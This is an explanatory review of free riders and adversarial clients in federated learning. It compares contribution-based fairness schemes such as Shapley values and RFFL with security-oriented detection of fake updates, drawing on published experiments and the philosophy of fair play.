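# Free riders and adversarial clients in federated learning: fairness, robustness and incentives

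## How federated learning works and which clients get penalised

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together without pooling their data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, a step called aggregation, and the next round starts from there. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google for phones, whose photos and typed messages are good training data but often too private to upload. Google has since used it for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple and Meta have built their own systems, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). Hospitals and banks also use it.

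Suppose a dozen hospitals and one small clinic are training a model together to read chest X-rays. After each round, the operator computes a contribution score for every client, an estimate of how much that client has added to the shared model. The clinic's score is low every time. The operator can drop the clinic's updates, give the clinic a worse model than the hospitals get, or do nothing.

Which of these is right depends on why the score is low. The clinic may have few patients, or unusual ones. Its scanner may be out of calibration. Someone there may be sending made-up updates to get the model without contributing, or trying to sabotage it. The operator can't check the clinic's data to find out, because federated learning is meant to keep that data at the clinic.

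### One training round

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the eligible clients. A phone might be eligible only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data.
4. The server aggregates the updates. Once enough clients have reported, it may drop the slow ones.
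5. The server applies the aggregate to the shared model.

A model for phones typically needs between 500 and 10,000 such rounds.

The usual rule for the fourth step is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the original paper. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe it as the most used aggregation algorithm. Say that $K$ clients take part in round $t$. Each starts from the current parameters $w_t$, splits its data into batches, and for every batch $b$ takes a small step that reduces the model's error $\ell$ on that batch:

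$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data, client $k$ sends back its parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, and the server takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, and all $K$ clients together have $n$. If the clinic has 500 X-rays and the hospitals have 49,500 in total, the clinic's weight is 500/50,000 = 0.01.

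The effect of a client that does nothing is easier to see after subtracting $w_t$ from both sides:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left(w^k_{t+1} - w_t\right)$$

A client that returns the model unchanged adds zero to this sum, but its examples still count in $n$. It therefore shrinks the round's progress by a fraction equal to its weight. At a weight of 0.01, hardly anyone would notice. However, the server has no access to the data, so in the basic scheme it has to rely on the $n_k$ each client reports. A clinic that claimed 49,500 X-rays and did no training would halve every step. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists a milder version among known threats, in which a client trains on a small dataset but claims it is a large one to collect rewards.

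### Institutions and phones

The clinic and the hospitals form a cross-silo federation, one made up of a few institutions. Avent and colleagues put the typical range at 2 to 100 clients. Each client is identifiable and takes part in every round, so the operator can track its behaviour over time.

A cross-device federation can include up to ten billion phones or sensors, by the same authors' estimate, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 train in a given round. A phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, and the server has no lasting identifier for it. In any round, 5% or more of the devices are likely to fail or drop out. Many such systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the combined update to the server but hides the individual ones. Daly and colleagues report that Google has used it to train Gboard language models. Secure aggregation helps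 protect privacy, but most scoring and filtering methods need the individual updates it hides. Withholding the finished model as a penalty also makes little sense, since many of the phones that receive it had no part in training it. Disputes about penalising particular clients are therefore mostly about cross-silo federations.

The automatic penalties that researchers propose are rare even in cross-silo federated learning. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on such projects. All of them described federations that rely on existing relationships and legal contracts. The contracts cover matters such as data, access to the model and penalties for violations. Clients and platforms did not actively consider contribution scoring, and the only real use that interviewees reported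 was by academic researchers, on a system separate from the clients' network.

The interviews also suggest that a small clinic's main obstacle may be joining a federation at all, rather than getting a low score once it has joined. Clients with the least or worst data often stand to gain the most from a shared model, and prospective partners worry that this is unfair. Federations tend to form among organisations of similar size and to require roughly equal contributions, which would keep many small clinics out.

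### Five kinds of client

A free rider takes the shared model while faking or withholding its share of the training. The simplest way is to send back the model it has just received. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) describes two better disguises: adding a little noise to the received model, or submitting the difference between the last two shared models. That difference is a real training step, but one the other clients have already taken. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) points out that if most clients were free riders, the model would be unlikely to improve, leaving them with nothing worth taking.

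Definitions of a free rider differ on whether intent matters. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* reserves the term for participants who want the model without contributing any data. Avent and colleagues describe the free-rider problem as one of competitors who contribute less and receive the same model, which could cover any low contributor, whatever the reason. The experiments in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) fall between the two. One client in five is a "non-adversarial free-rider" that has very little data and duplicates it until its dataset matches the average size, so a score based on dataset size alone would miss it. Without the duplication, this client would be much like the small clinic.

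An adversarial client sends harmful updates on purpose, either to ruin the model or to plant a specific error in it. The literature often calls such clients "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing that also covers machines that malfunction and send arbitrary values. Crude attacks stand out, but an attacker who can see the model or the honest updates can make a malicious update similar to the honest ones in size and spread.

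A faulty client sends bad updates unintentionally. Avent and colleagues give as examples a software bug that inverts the pixels of every image, a low-resolution camera whose pictures the system scales up, and a user who mislabels an example by tapping the wrong button. They note that one can view such corruption as a mild form of poisoning, the term for deliberate damage. This similarity also makes it hard for the server to tell the two apart.

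Constrained clients are honest but contribute little because they lack data, computing power, energy or a good connection. Laws and institutional rules can also limit what a client may collect or share, and *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) counts these limits among the differences that shape participation.

The last kind is the atypical client, whose data differ from most others'. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hospitals that specialise in different diseases and so hold different mixes of records. Training on different mixes moves the model in different directions. Avent and colleagues warn that a method that discards updates far from the median may treat unusual users as noise.

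| Client | Intent | Ability to contribute | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | To get the model without the work | Often good, but unused | No change, noise, or a copy of an earlier step; perhaps an inflated data count |
| Adversarial | To damage or steer the model | Usually good | An outlier, or an update made to resemble honest ones |
| Faulty | Honest | Impaired until someone fixes the fault | Noisy, odd or missing updates |
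| Constrained | Honest | Low | Late, missing or low-weight updates |
| Atypical | Honest | Good, and sometimes the only source of rare cases | Updates that point away from the majority |

These kinds of client can overlap. A clinic with 500 X-rays, most of them from retired miners, is both constrained and atypical. The operator has direct evidence only for the last column of the table, so a low contribution score could fit any row. But the case for a penalty depends largely on the two columns before the last.

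### Excluding an update and withholding the model

People debating penalties often confuse excluding a client's update with withholding the model. To exclude an update, the server sets the client's weight to zero in the aggregation and scales up the other weights. The client can still download the shared model. Withholding the model means giving the client a degraded version or none, though the server may keep using that client's updates.

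If the clinic's updates are poisoned, excluding them protects the model, whereas giving the clinic a worse model would leave everyone else's poisoned. Excluding a free rider's empty updates restores the lost progress, but the free rider still receives the model, which is all it wanted, unless the server withholds it.

Exclusion harms an honest client indirectly. The shared model no longer learns from the clinic's patients, so it may read their X-rays less accurately. The loss depends on how much those patients differ from the hospitals' patients, so the atypical clients that a filter is most likely to flag also have the most to lose. Withholding harms the client directly and does not by itself make the shared model more accurate. It can help only by changing behaviour, either by making free riding less attractive or by reassuring the hospitals that others are not benefiting from their work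 without contributing.

Some reputation schemes keep a running score for each client, and that score can trigger both penalties. A client can also be excluded without being suspected of anything. Under the most common setup, the server discards updates that miss the deadline, and many selection methods set thresholds for bandwidth, speed or local accuracy. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, observe that such thresholds can repeatedly select the same strong clients while weaker ones drop out of training and may leave the system.

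### What researchers mean by fairness

At least four ideas go by the name of fairness in this literature, and they disagree about the clinic.

*Collaborative fairness* is the principle that a client's reward, often the quality of the model it receives, should match its contribution. This principle justifies giving the clinic a worse model if the score measures contribution correctly. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2025) supports the principle on practical grounds, because an operator who treats all clients alike regardless of contribution will find it harder to attract good ones.

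*Performance fairness* means that the model should work about equally well for all clients. Researchers usually measure it by how much accuracy varies between clients, though some instead try to raise the accuracy of the worst-served client. Deliberately giving the clinic a worse model violates this principle. Huang and colleagues note that a shared model already tends to work badly for clients with little data or unusual data.

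*Group fairness* applies to the people the model makes decisions about, and requires that those decisions not disadvantage them by sex, race or another protected trait. Whether penalising the clinic violates group fairness depends on who its patients are, and the server usually doesn't have that information.

*Participation fairness* is the principle that under-represented clients should have a real chance to take part in training, for instance through a minimum number of rounds for each. It is a reason not to drop the clinic's updates, but it offers little guidance on which model the clinic should get.

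*Robustness* is a separate goal. Raj P V and colleagues define it as a system's ability to withstand threats, or recover from them automatically, while performing reliably.

Researchers who start from collaborative fairness hold that clients should benefit in proportion to what they contribute, so those that contribute little should receive a weaker model. Security researchers see free riders and attackers as threats, and want the operator to detect them and exclude their updates. Researchers who work on incentives expect free riding when clients lose more than they gain by training honestly, and propose changing the rewards until honest training is worthwhile. Critics such as Taik and colleagues argue that these penalties protect the system but can harm honest clients with few resources or unusual data.

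## The view that fairness requires rewarding clients by contribution

In standard federated learning, every client ends up with the same model, however much it contributed. Supporters of collaborative fairness consider this unjust to the clients that contribute the most. In *How to Democratise and Protect AI*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020) say they are the first to address the problem, and they illustrate it with three parties that all end up with the same model. One has enough good data to train a 90% accurate model by itself, and another could reach 80%. The third has no data and uploads random or carefully crafted updates that do not harm the training.

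Xu and Lyu (2021) stress in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* that good data can take a lot of time and money to collect, as in clinical trials. They argue that, because clients are self-interested and often compete with each other, sharing the model equally is unfair to those that spent the most on their data and gives every client less reason to collect better data.

Supporters of this view also make a practical argument. In an example from a 2019 book on federated learning, a large bank may refuse to work with smaller banks, which have fewer customers and lower-quality data, because it fears that nobody will compensate it fairly. Shi, Yu and Leung (2021), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, warn that losing such clients may also make the model generalise poorly.

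The claim that fairness requires rewarding clients by contribution needs an argument separate from the worry about recruitment. If a regulator forced the large bank to join, recruitment would not be a problem, but the bank could still object to subsidising its rivals. And a threat to leave is evidence of bargaining power, which a client can have even if it has been treated fairly.

### Fair play

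Philosophers have long discussed free riding that harms nobody. Taking a model could be a case of this, since a copy takes almost no resources to make and leaves every other copy intact, and it isn't obvious how that wrongs anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes H. L. A. Hart's 1955 principle that when people restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls later narrowed this to say that a person must do their part under an institution's rules if the institution is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits. Philosophers call this the principle of fairness, or of fair play.

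Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, imagines someone who rides without paying in a town whose buses rely on passengers' honesty. She may harm nobody, but she enjoys a privilege that exists only because the other passengers don't claim it. Cullity argues that her conduct is unfair because she gives herself this preferential treatment. Similarly, the third party in the example from Lyu and colleagues excuses itself from training but takes a model that exists only because the other two trained honestly.

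Cullity sets three conditions for calling a refusal to pay unfair:

- The person must gain on balance from the scheme, after counting the cost of complying with it.
- Treating all comparable demands as binding must not leave practically everyone worse off.
- The refusal must not be a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

The second condition deals with a problem Robert Nozick raised in 1974. If receiving a benefit were enough to create a debt, people could throw books into your house and then demand payment. This problem hardly arises in federated learning, where a client chooses to join and has to download the model to benefit from it.

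The first condition protects people for whom contributing would be too great a burden. Cullity considers a poor resident whose street receives an unusually lavish cleaning service. The price may be reasonable for the work, but the resident would be worse off paying than going without, so refusing to pay isn't unfair. Arneson (2011), replying to critics of the principle, describes people who have no way of contributing their fair share because following the rules would burden them and benefit nobody. He holds that it is not wrong for them to take the benefit without contributing.

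In the standard examples, the free rider could easily have contributed. *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance* (Song, 2023) describes a daycare cooperative in which one parent drops off her children every morning and never takes a shift, although her job is flexible enough to allow it. If she worked fixed hours far away, the accusation of free riding would be much weaker. In *Three Questions*, the political theorist Stuart White similarly asks whether it is fair to enforce a duty to contribute to society regardless of how assets and opportunities are distributed. In a passage that the Citizen's Income Trust quotes from his 2003 book, he applies the duty to citizens who have a generous enough share of the social product and "sufficiently good opportunities for productive contribution".

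Fair play therefore gives an operator good grounds for complaint against a client that could have trained honestly but faked its updates, and much weaker grounds against the small clinic. *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi, 2018) argues that the principle obliges people who accept a scheme's benefits to follow its rules, but not to correct every imbalance between what people contribute and what they receive. School basketball teams from a poor district and a rich one can play fair with each other if the rules of the game are fair. On this reading, a clinic that trains in every round has done its part, whether it has 500 X-rays or 50,000.

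A federation could write proportional rewards into its rules. Tosi compares the rules of a cooperative scheme to the terms of a contract, so a clinic that knew the rules when it joined would have little reason to complain that they surprised it. But Tosi also holds that nobody owes obedience to unfair rules, which leaves open whether a proportional rule is fair. Supporters of collaborative fairness usually turn to game theory to argue that it is.

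### The Shapley value

Game theorists call a group of players a coalition and write $v(C)$ for what the coalition $C$ can achieve together. In machine learning, $v(C)$ is the quality of a model trained on the coalition's combined data. The best-known way to divide up the credit is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the clients join one at a time. Credit each with the improvement it brings when it joins, then average over every possible order:

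$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i}) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is one of the $n!$ orders in which $n$ clients can join, and $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of clients that come before client $i$ in that order.

Suppose two hospitals and a clinic train a model, and we rate its quality from 0 to 100. Either hospital could reach 60 alone, and the clinic 50. The two hospitals together reach 80. The clinic's cases mostly duplicate theirs, so it adds only 2 points to one hospital or to both, and all three together reach 82. A client's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds across all the orders in which the clients could join. The clinic adds 50 points in the third of orders where it joins first and 2 points in the rest, so its Shapley value is 18. Each hospital's is 32, and the three values add up to 82.

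The argument for calling this division fair rests on axioms, conditions that any fair rule should meet. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, use four, which they adapt from work by Sim and colleagues in 2020:

- *Uselessness*: a client whose data improve no coalition gets a worthless reward.
- *Symmetry*: two clients that would add the same to every coalition get equal rewards.
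- *Strict desirability*: a client that would add more than another to some coalition, and less to none, gets a larger reward.
- *Strict monotonicity*: if a client's data become more valuable to some coalition and nothing else changes, its reward goes up, unless it already has the best available.

When the reward is money, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a few axioms: versions of uselessness and symmetry, plus the requirements that the shares sum to the total and that the shares from two separate games add up when the games merge. This uniqueness is a large part of its appeal, because anyone who accepts the axioms must also accept the division.

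### Why a model needs different rules from money

If the hospitals and the clinic had together earned 82 million dollars, the Shapley value would give each hospital 32 million and the clinic 18 million. Unlike money, the model of quality 82 can go to all three at once. If the operator instead handed out models of quality 32, 32 and 18, each hospital would get a far worse model than it could have trained alone.

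Sim and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that the shares add up to the total. Under their rules, no client can receive a better model than the coalition has produced, and at least one client must receive the best. They also want every client to get at least what it could achieve by itself, a condition known as individual rationality. Filter and colleagues keep this framework, in which client $i$ receives a model of quality

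$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi^*}\right)^{\rho} v(N)$$

Here $\phi^*$ is the largest value any client has, $v(N)$ is the quality of the model that all clients train together, and the operator picks $\rho$ between 0 and 1. At $\rho = 0$ every client gets the full model, while at $\rho = 1$ a client with half the largest value gets a model with half the full model's quality.

In the example, the hospitals get a model of quality 82 whatever $\rho$ the operator picks. At $\rho = 1$ the clinic gets a model of quality $18/32 \times 82$, or about 46, which is worse than the model of quality 50 it could have trained alone. Individual rationality requires a $\rho$ of at most about 0.86 here. At $\rho = 0.5$ the clinic gets 61.5.

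Filter and colleagues then change how the rule measures contribution. They replace the difference that a client makes with a ratio:

$$\frac{v(C \cup \{i\})}{v(C)} - 1$$

Under Filter and colleagues' rule, raising a model's quality from 10 to 20 counts as a 100% improvement and raising it from 80 to 90 counts as 12.5%, whereas the ordinary Shapley value treats the two gains as equal. In their simulation with seven clients of different sizes, the rule was more favorable to the smaller clients at intermediate values of $\rho$.

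In the clinic example, however, their rule is much harsher. A ratio to zero is undefined, so the rule gives no credit for joining first, and the clinic earned nearly all of its 18 points that way. At $\rho = 1$, the quality of the clinic's model drops from 46 to about 8. Yet Filter and colleagues prove that their rule meets the same four axioms as the ordinary one. They conclude that the axioms no longer determine a unique rule once the reward can be copied. An operator could accept all four and still not know whether fairness requires giving the clinic a model of quality 46 or about 8.

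### How a reputation scheme works

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. For the dozen hospitals and one clinic of the earlier example, the server would have to evaluate a model for each of 8,191 coalitions. Practical schemes use scores that are easier to compute. In 2020, Lyu, Xu and colleagues proposed Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning (CFFL), in which the server tests contributions on its own validation dataset and gives better models to the clients that score well. But many servers have no suitable validation data, so Xu and Lyu designed their next scheme, Robust and Fair Federated Learning (RFFL), to work without it.

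RFFL is no longer the state of the art, but it shows clearly how a score can control both whose updates count and who gets a good model. Each round has five steps:

1. *Aggregation.* Each client uploads its update $\Delta w_i$. The server scales all the updates to the same length and adds them up, weighted by the clients' reputations from the previous round. Sending a huge update or claiming a huge dataset therefore gains a client nothing.
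2. *Scoring.* The server compares each update with the aggregate by cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$. This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
3. *Averaging over time.* The new reputation is a moving average, $r_i^{(t)} = 0.95\, r_i^{(t-1)} + 0.05 \cos(\Delta w_g^{(t)}, \Delta w_i^{(t)})$, where $\Delta w_g^{(t)}$ is the aggregate. One bad round does limited damage.
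4. *Removal.* The reputations of the remaining clients add up to 1, so an equal share among $N$ clients would be $1/N$. The server removes any client whose reputation falls below a third of that, $1/(3N)$, and never readmits it.
5. *Download.* A client may download $D \times r_i / \max_j r_j$ of the aggregate's $D$ parameters. The server sends the largest changes, after subtracting what the client itself contributed.

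For example, a client with a reputation of 0.05 in a federation where the highest is 0.20 has a quota of $0.05/0.20$, or a quarter of the parameters. If the model has a million parameters, the client receives the 250,000 largest changes. With ten clients, the threshold for removal is about 0.033, so this client stays in. If its reputation fell to 0.03, it would have to train alone from then on. It would get no warning, because the server doesn't show clients their reputations.

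The score measures agreement with the other clients, especially those that already have high reputations. Xu and Lyu treat agreement as a sign of quality because they reason that good data move the model quickly towards lower error. This is sensible when clients hold similar data, but RFFL will mark down an atypical client even if its updates are accurate and useful.

### What the experiments found

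Xu and Lyu measure collaborative fairness as the correlation between clients' contributions and the accuracy of the models they hold at the end. As a proxy for each client's contribution, they use the accuracy of a model trained on that client's data alone. A score of 100 means that final accuracy increases exactly linearly with this standalone accuracy.

They tested RFFL on two standard image datasets: MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs. In some runs the clients had different amounts of data. In others they had equal amounts but different numbers of classes, so that one client might have examples of only a single digit. The results with ten clients were as follows, in per cent:

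| Data | Measure | Training alone | FedAvg | CFFL | RFFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unequal amounts | Fairness | – | 77 | 92 | 98 |
| | Average accuracy | 88 | 92 | 85 | 95 |
| MNIST, unequal classes | Fairness | – | 65 | 81 | 99.8 |
| | Average accuracy | 53 | 53 | 34 | 73 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal amounts | Fairness | – | 41 | 73 | 99 |
| | Average accuracy | 43 | 47 | 35 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal classes | Fairness | – | 79 | 81 | 99.9 |
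| | Average accuracy | 31 | 32 | 22 | 35 |

CFFL achieved fairness, but the average client would have done better training alone. RFFL seems to beat FedAvg on both fairness and accuracy. However, the accuracy figures are for the clients' final local models, which differ widely under FedAvg. With MNIST classes split unequally among clients, the average accuracy is 53% and the best client reaches 93%, which could not happen if every client used the shared model.

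In Xu and Lyu's free-rider tests, honest clients got more accurate models from FedAvg than from RFFL. Xu and Lyu added two free riders, which uploaded random numbers, to ten honest clients with equal amounts of MNIST data. RFFL removed both free riders within five rounds, while FedAvg left them in. Each honest client still reached 97% accuracy under FedAvg, compared with 91% to 94% under RFFL. When the clients had unequal amounts of data, FedAvg again gave everyone 97%, while RFFL's results ranged from 86% for the client with the least data to 95% for those with the most. Xu and Lyu explain that random updates average out to zero, so they hardly affect FedAvg. Even eleven free riders alongside ten honest clients did no visible harm.

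RFFL withstood sabotage far better than FedAvg. When two clients multiplied their updates by −100, accuracy fell to 10% under FedAvg, no better than guessing among ten digits, but stayed between 92% and 94% under RFFL.

These free riders were also the easiest kind to catch. If a free rider used the disguise described earlier and sent back the last change in the shared model, its update would point in roughly the same direction as the honest clients' updates, and it would probably earn a good reputation.

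When Xu and Lyu tested RFFL with clients that labelled every 1 as a 7 but were otherwise honest, it failed to remove some of them, probably because most of what they sent was useful. In other runs, five honest clients trained with two, five or ten such attackers, and in almost all of these runs RFFL removed the honest clients and kept only the attackers. Attackers were the majority only in the runs with ten, so RFFL must also have removed honest clients in runs where attackers did not outnumber them, although Xu and Lyu present the result as what happens when attackers are the majority.

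The honest clients still scored well, because a client with its own share of MNIST can reach about 91% alone. A clinic that joined a federation because it could not train a good model on its own would not have that fallback. Xu and Lyu acknowledge that it is hard to tell these attackers from honest clients with small or poor datasets, and leave the problem to future work.

The fairness measure also has weaknesses. Standalone accuracy depends on the data a client has, not on what it sends. A bank with excellent records that faked every update would have a high standalone accuracy, so the measure would count it as deserving one of the best models. Correlation also ignores the overall size of the gaps between clients' final accuracies. If three clients could reach 80%, 85% and 90% alone, final accuracies of 94%, 95% and 96% would score a perfect 100, as would final accuracies of 10%, 50% and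 90%.

### Schemes since RFFL

Later schemes mostly kept the same two stages of computing a score and then setting a reward, but they differ in how they compute the score. CGSV uses the similarity between updates, much as RFFL does, while FedAVE uses performance on a validation set and FedSAC uses the results of clients' standalone training.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*, tested these three reward schemes and CFFL on 259,480 US patient records. Each client was a state, and the task was to predict pancreatic cancer early. The states differed in how many patients they had and what those patients were like. States training alone averaged 70.4% accuracy, slightly better than with FedAvg (70.1%) or any of the four reward schemes (68.3% to 69.6%).

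Yu and colleagues also found that the scores from CFFL, CGSV and FedAVE tracked standalone accuracy less closely than a client's share of the data did. Their scheme, FedAKD, does not score contributions. Each client keeps a local model alongside its copy of the shared model. The local model first learns from the copy, using all of the client's data. The copy then learns from the local model, using only the examples that the local model gets right. The server averages the copies in the usual way and sends every client the same result.

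FedAKD reached an average accuracy of 71.2% on the patient records, slightly higher than clients achieved by training alone. It scored 78 on the correlation measure of fairness, while the four older schemes scored between 38 and 71. Clients with better data end up with better local models because they have more to learn from. A scheme can therefore score well on the field's measure of collaborative fairness without the server giving any client a degraded model.

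Other researchers are still looking for a better contribution score. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026), for instance, proposes one that needs no validation data. A better score would help an operator rank clients correctly, but the operator would still have to decide whether the lowest-ranked client should get a worse model, and how much worse.

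### Whether a small contribution justifies a worse model

If clients should be rewarded by contribution, a hospital that contributes more than a clinic should receive a greater reward. The operator can either give the hospital something extra, such as money, earlier access or more say over the next project, or make the clinic's model worse.

Paying the clinic less money leaves more for others, but giving it a worse model does not benefit the hospital. In the MNIST test with free riders and unequal data, RFFL gave the smallest honest client a model with 86% accuracy, compared with 97% under FedAvg, and the largest got 95%. The clients with the most data had a larger lead over the rest, but their models were worse than under FedAvg.

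The axioms don't justify a seriously degraded model either, so supporters need a further premise. Strict desirability requires the hospital's reward to be larger than the clinic's, but any difference will do. At $\rho = 0.01$ the clinic in the earlier example would get a model of quality 81.5 instead of 82, and the axioms would still hold.

Competition can be a reason to withhold a model from clients that contribute less. Part of the value of a fraud-detection model to a large bank may be that its rivals don't have it. If they receive the same model, the large bank loses an advantage that its own data helped to create. Xu and Lyu assume this kind of setting when they describe clients as "ultimately competing against each other". But clients often don't compete. A city hospital, for example, loses nothing when a clinic 200 miles away gets better at reading X-rays.

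Another possible premise is that giving low contributors a worse model will push them to contribute more. This could work on a client with spare data or computing power. But a clinic that already trains on every X-ray it has can't respond by finding more patients.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a "non-credible" party may follow the protocol faithfully and simply have little data, or data very different from the majority's. They still consider it reasonable for the others to give such a party low credibility or even isolate it. Their credibility rating reflects how useful one party's updates are to another, so a low rating is a good reason for the others to stop using that party's updates. It is a weaker reason to refuse the party access to their own updates, since sharing them would do the others little harm unless they compete with that party.

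Supporters can argue that a weaker model is not a penalty. The clinic could reach 50 alone, so if it receives a model of quality 61.5, it has gained 11.5 points from other people's data, and nobody owes it the remaining 20.5. Whether this is a smaller gift or a penalty depends on whether we compare it with what the clinic could do alone or with what everyone would get under equal sharing. Calling it a gift is reasonable as long as the operator guarantees that no client falls below its standalone level, but the average results for the older schemes on patient records suggest that this guarantee often fails in practice. The description also fits better when the clinic's data add almost nothing than when they include cases that no hospital has.

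A client that could have trained honestly but chose to fake its updates violates fair play, whether or not it competes with the others. Cullity says that unfairness alone doesn't entitle people to force a free rider to pay. But withholding the next copy of the model involves no force and needs much less justification.

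## The view that free riders are a security threat

Security researchers start from the fact that a client that fakes its updates deceives the server, whether or not it also wrongs the other clients. The server can't see anyone's data, so it has to take each update as evidence that some training happened, and a made-up update is false evidence. Raj P V and colleagues call free riders "deceptive participants" and discuss them alongside attackers who poison the model or plant backdoors, which are hidden errors that a chosen input triggers.

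Researchers who take this view start with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They then test whether a defence stops that attacker. This test does not measure whether the defence treats every client fairly.

This view has much to recommend it. An operator can reject a forged update without first deciding what each client's fair share is. Contracts can oblige a hospital to train on its data, but as *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* points out, they don't provide a way to check that it did. If a server can't distinguish made-up updates from real ones, it may also be accepting malicious ones.

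The model may also be worth stealing, and a free rider receives a copy of it. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021) note in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* that owners of valuable models may prefer to sell access through an online service, sometimes with a limit on queries, so that customers never hold the model.

### How free riders fake updates

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, were the first to study free riding as an attack. They suggest that a client may fake its updates because it lacks suitable data, worries about privacy or wants to save computing power. A client could also train on an unrelated dataset, but the server could catch that by checking accuracy on validation data. Lin and colleagues therefore concentrate on fakes built from what the server has already sent the client. Besides the disguises described earlier, they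 tried adding noise to the last change in the shared model.

Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 100 clients training a small network to read handwritten digits. One popular detector compresses and reconstructs each update, on the theory that unusual updates should produce larger errors. In one test, the lone free rider had the smallest error of all 100 clients, probably because its fake numbers varied less than real ones and were easier to memorise. Their own detector, STD-DAGMM, also measures how much the numbers in each update vary, and it picked out a single free rider in each of their tests.

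When 20 of the 100 clients were free riders, no threshold cleanly separated them from the honest clients. Lin and colleagues left catching them all "without too many false positives" to future work.

### Whether training still works

Fraboni and colleagues asked how free riders affect the model. Suppose the free riders declare a share $s$ of all the data and return the shared model unchanged. As shown earlier, each round then moves the model only $1-s$ times as far as the honest clients alone would have moved it. Training settles when a round no longer changes the model. For any $s$ below 1, that happens only where the honest clients would have settled by themselves, so the free riders slow training but don't change where it ends up.

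Fraboni and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for the randomness of real training. The expected difference between the models with and without free riders shrinks to zero if honest training would have converged and a quadratic curve approximates each client's error well near its minimum. The result also holds for free riders that add noise, though the final model then varies more from run to run unless the noise fades as training goes on. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues report that training also converges when free riders reuse earlier changes.

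The slowdown can be large. If the honest clients alone would halve the remaining distance to the final model in every round, then adding free riders who declare a share $s$ of the data means each round multiplies that distance by $s + (1-s)/2$ instead. Shrinking the distance to 1% of its initial value takes about 7 rounds without free riders, 16 if they declare half the data, and 90 if they declare nine-tenths of it.

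The experiments show a similar pattern. Fraboni and colleagues trained models with five honest clients to classify images and to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text. They added enough free riders to make up about 15%, 50% or 90% of all clients. At 50%, training on Shakespeare was slightly slower. At 90%, it was too slow to finish in a reasonable number of rounds. Even then, the accuracy was within the range that honest clients reached without free riders, because the model gains most of its accuracy early in training.

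### What harm remains

*Incentive-Based Federated Learning* says that training usually converges despite free riders, but that they still degrade the model. This is compatible with Fraboni and colleagues' result if the operator stops after a fixed number of rounds, because slower training then produces a worse model. If the operator keeps going, the honest clients spend more time and computing power. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) describes this extra burden and shows that a detector can reduce it. In its simulation with 100 clients, removing the detected free riders brought training back to nearly its normal speed.

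Fraboni and colleagues also worry about intellectual property and privacy, since someone who holds a model can sometimes infer information about its training data. But honest clients hold the same model and could leak or probe it just as easily. Free riding adds to the risk mainly by letting a competitor or spy join without having any data. Vetting new members would deal with much of that risk, and a federation of a dozen hospitals probably vets them already.

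When clients are paid, a free rider can take some of the money. Otherwise, the main loss is often that someone benefits from others' work without contributing, which is again the fair play complaint. Free riding is therefore usually closer to theft than to sabotage, and there is little reason to treat it as urgently as poisoning unless there are many free riders or the model is valuable.

### How S2-WEF looks for free riders

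Most early detectors examined only the finished update. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* that a free rider can copy the result of training more easily than the process. Under their WEF-Defense (short for "weight evolving frequency"), each client therefore submits a record of how its model's weights, or parameters, changed during training.

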